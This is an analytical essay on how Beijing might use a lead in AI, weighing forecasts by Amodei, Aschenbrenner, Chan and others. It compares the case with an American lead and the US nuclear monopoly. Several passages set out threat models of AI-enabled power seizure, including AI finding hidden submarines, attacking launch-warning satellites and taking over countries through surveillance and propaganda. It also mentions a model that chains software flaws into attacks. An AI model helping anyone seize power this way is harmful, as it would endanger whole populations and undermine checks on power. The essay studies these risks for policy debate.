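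Suppose Vietnam's hospitals and police relied on the Chinese service, and Vietnam started a court case over the South China Sea. If Beijing then cut off the service, that would fit both the Sinocentric reading and selective revision, so it would do little to tell them apart. A dispute unrelated to core interests would be a better test. If Hanoi lost the service after putting tariffs on Chinese electric cars or backing a rival candidate to run a UN agency, that would strongly support the Sinocentric reading. Its supporters can't yet point to many cases like that.

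Standards would change less in two years than the other three areas, because technical bodies often take longer than that to agree on one. Installed systems would tie customers to Chinese suppliers sooner than any standard from WAICO could.

Sales of security tools are the easiest part to predict, because Beijing has never made them conditional on a buyer's human rights record. A better AI model would make surveillance systems more useful, for example by letting a small police force search millions of recorded calls for signs of a planned protest. Three of the four readings imply that Beijing would allow these sales, and only the cooperative reading implies a change in policy.

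China's security services would also use the model, though none of the initiatives discusses this. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, the Party could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Chinese law would help the Party do this, because since September 2021 it has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. But governments with good hackers, including the American one, also collect such flaws, so this conduct would be weak evidence of what kind of world order Beijing wants.

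The greatest danger in the example comes from the lead's end date. If Chinese leaders expected to lose the lead in 2031, they might decide to press Taiwan while they still had it. The past record offers limited reassurance, since Beijing has put off a decision on Taiwan for decades partly because it believed that time was on its side. A temporary lead could reverse that belief, though it might also make leaders more patient if they expected the gains from AI to strengthen China permanently.

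### What forecasters expect

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears could misuse powerful AI to seize power, because China is second only to the United States in AI, is an autocracy, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders at home, and that people sometimes refuse but AI systems may not. He also argues that a country could consistently outwit foreign rivals that lacked comparable AI.

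Anthropic's paper describes what might happen by 2028 if China were close behind the United States in AI. Chinese companies would run data centres in many poorer countries, using older chips and models that are cheap and "good enough". This would give the Party influence over those markets, while its hackers broke into more foreign networks. China doesn't need a lead for any of this, so an American lead of a few months might not prevent it, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

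Critics dispute that repression at home implies danger abroad. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei's argument as strange, because he concedes that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer. Bauschard calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis doubts a different assumption, that a country would win a permanent advantage by being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

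The critics are right that a surveillance state won't necessarily try to conquer other countries. But Amodei's argument about other countries is mostly about capability, and Beijing wouldn't need a plan for world rule to use a large advantage over Taiwan. His claim that an advantage in models would be large enough is weaker. For a modest lead, Bauschard's questions remain unanswered.

Other analysts expect Beijing to care more about using AI widely than about having the most powerful model. Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Chinese cloud companies are expanding in emerging markets. American Affairs, an American policy journal, suggests that this focus on wide use is a sincere choice rather than a way of settling for second place.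 *Beyond the AI race*, from the Chinese university think tank Tsinghua CISS, says that China seeks wider access to AI instead of technological supremacy, and cites a pledge of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, reporting that since mid-2025 official plans have tied the most advanced models to industrial upgrading, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It also reports that Beijing sees AGI as a means of gaining international power. In this account, the leadership wants breakthroughs and wide use at the same time and expects each to help the other.

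Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A country with few chips has to make the most of small models. If China took the lead, that shortage would probably have eased, removing some of the reasons for its present priorities. The forecast that Beijing will favour wide use is therefore most reliable while China is behind.

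It is safer to predict that Beijing would use an AI lead for control at home. The Party has put its own security first under every leader, and AI gives it new worries as well as new tools. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that some of the dangers Beijing's plan poses to China may grow if the plan succeeds. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) finds that Beijing, in its vision of AI governance, rejects systems that train themselves beyond human control. Leaders who fear losing control of AI might hold back their best laboratory even while China was ahead, though they might also worry that a rival would use the pause to overtake them.

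### When rivals can no longer resist

A lead is decisive if rivals can neither resist nor catch up. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives an early version of the fear that authoritarians could gain such a lead. He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and thinks authoritarians could use it to conquer the world.

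Amodei sets out how this might work. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the country in front may pull further ahead. Drones and cyberdefences protect a country only if its AI is as good as the attacker's. Nuclear weapons might not deter the leader either, because its AI could perhaps find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. The leader might also take over countries through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He admits that some of these methods may not work, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on their failing.

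We can infer little about such a world from the comparison cases, because the other side had options in each one. Washington could offer to suspend its ownership rule, Japan could buy from Australia, and Paraguay could turn to Chile. We don't know what Beijing would have demanded if they had lacked alternatives.

The Party has come closest to unchecked power inside China. In Xinjiang and Hong Kong it used that power to remove organized opposition, and in Xinjiang it also tried to change how people lived and worshipped. It regards both places as Chinese, so its record there doesn't show that it would want to govern Kenya or Spain. But that record gives little reason to expect restraint towards Taiwan, or towards critics abroad. Hong Kong's security law is already written to cover people anywhere in the world.

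A decisive lead could also push a cautious government to control other countries. If Beijing wanted only to be safe, its greatest remaining danger would be another country building equally powerful AI. To prevent this, it would have to monitor foreign laboratories, limit their access to chips, and perhaps inspect their data centres. Other states could remain formally independent, but they would have lost control over the most important technology of the time. A government that began with selective revision would then have built something close to a Sinocentric order for defensive reasons.

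Beijing could also offer to share control through an international body. The cooperative reading would predict this, and Beijing could frame the offer in the terms it already uses about human control and equal access. But it has never given up a major strategic advantage in this way. It has also been cautious about binding limits on AI while behind, which doesn't suggest that it would be keener on them when ahead.

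### The same question about an American lead

Much of this reasoning doesn't depend on China's political system. The United States holds the lead now and already decides who may buy the best chips. Under President Biden, it introduced a rule that limited access to its technology worldwide. The Wire China reports that the rule was partly meant to keep the United States ahead of China in AGI. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 but kept strict controls on China.

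Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares the AI supply chain among its members and denies it to outsiders. He would steadily make joining more attractive and staying out less attractive. Members would keep their sovereignty, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. A Chinese critic could describe this as an order centred on the United States, in which states keep formal independence but are penalised for refusing its terms.

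But the content of those terms matters. A ban on mass surveillance protects people from their governments, while a demand for silence about Xinjiang shields Beijing from criticism. Americans can also vote out leaders who abuse an AI lead, and courts and newspapers can expose them. These checks are weaker for people elsewhere, such as Kenyans, who can't vote in American elections. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the next danger after the Chinese Communist Party, because a few people with AI could get around the usual safeguards. He also lists AI companies as a danger.

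The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest historical case. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In 1946 it offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority, but only after inspections and controls were in place. Moscow refused because it would have had to give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs.

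The same problem could block an agreement on AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that democracies try to coordinate the pace of AI development with authoritarian governments, if each side can verify what the other does. Anthropic had argued in May that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. If Beijing thinks the same about its own position, it will want to catch up before it accepts limits.
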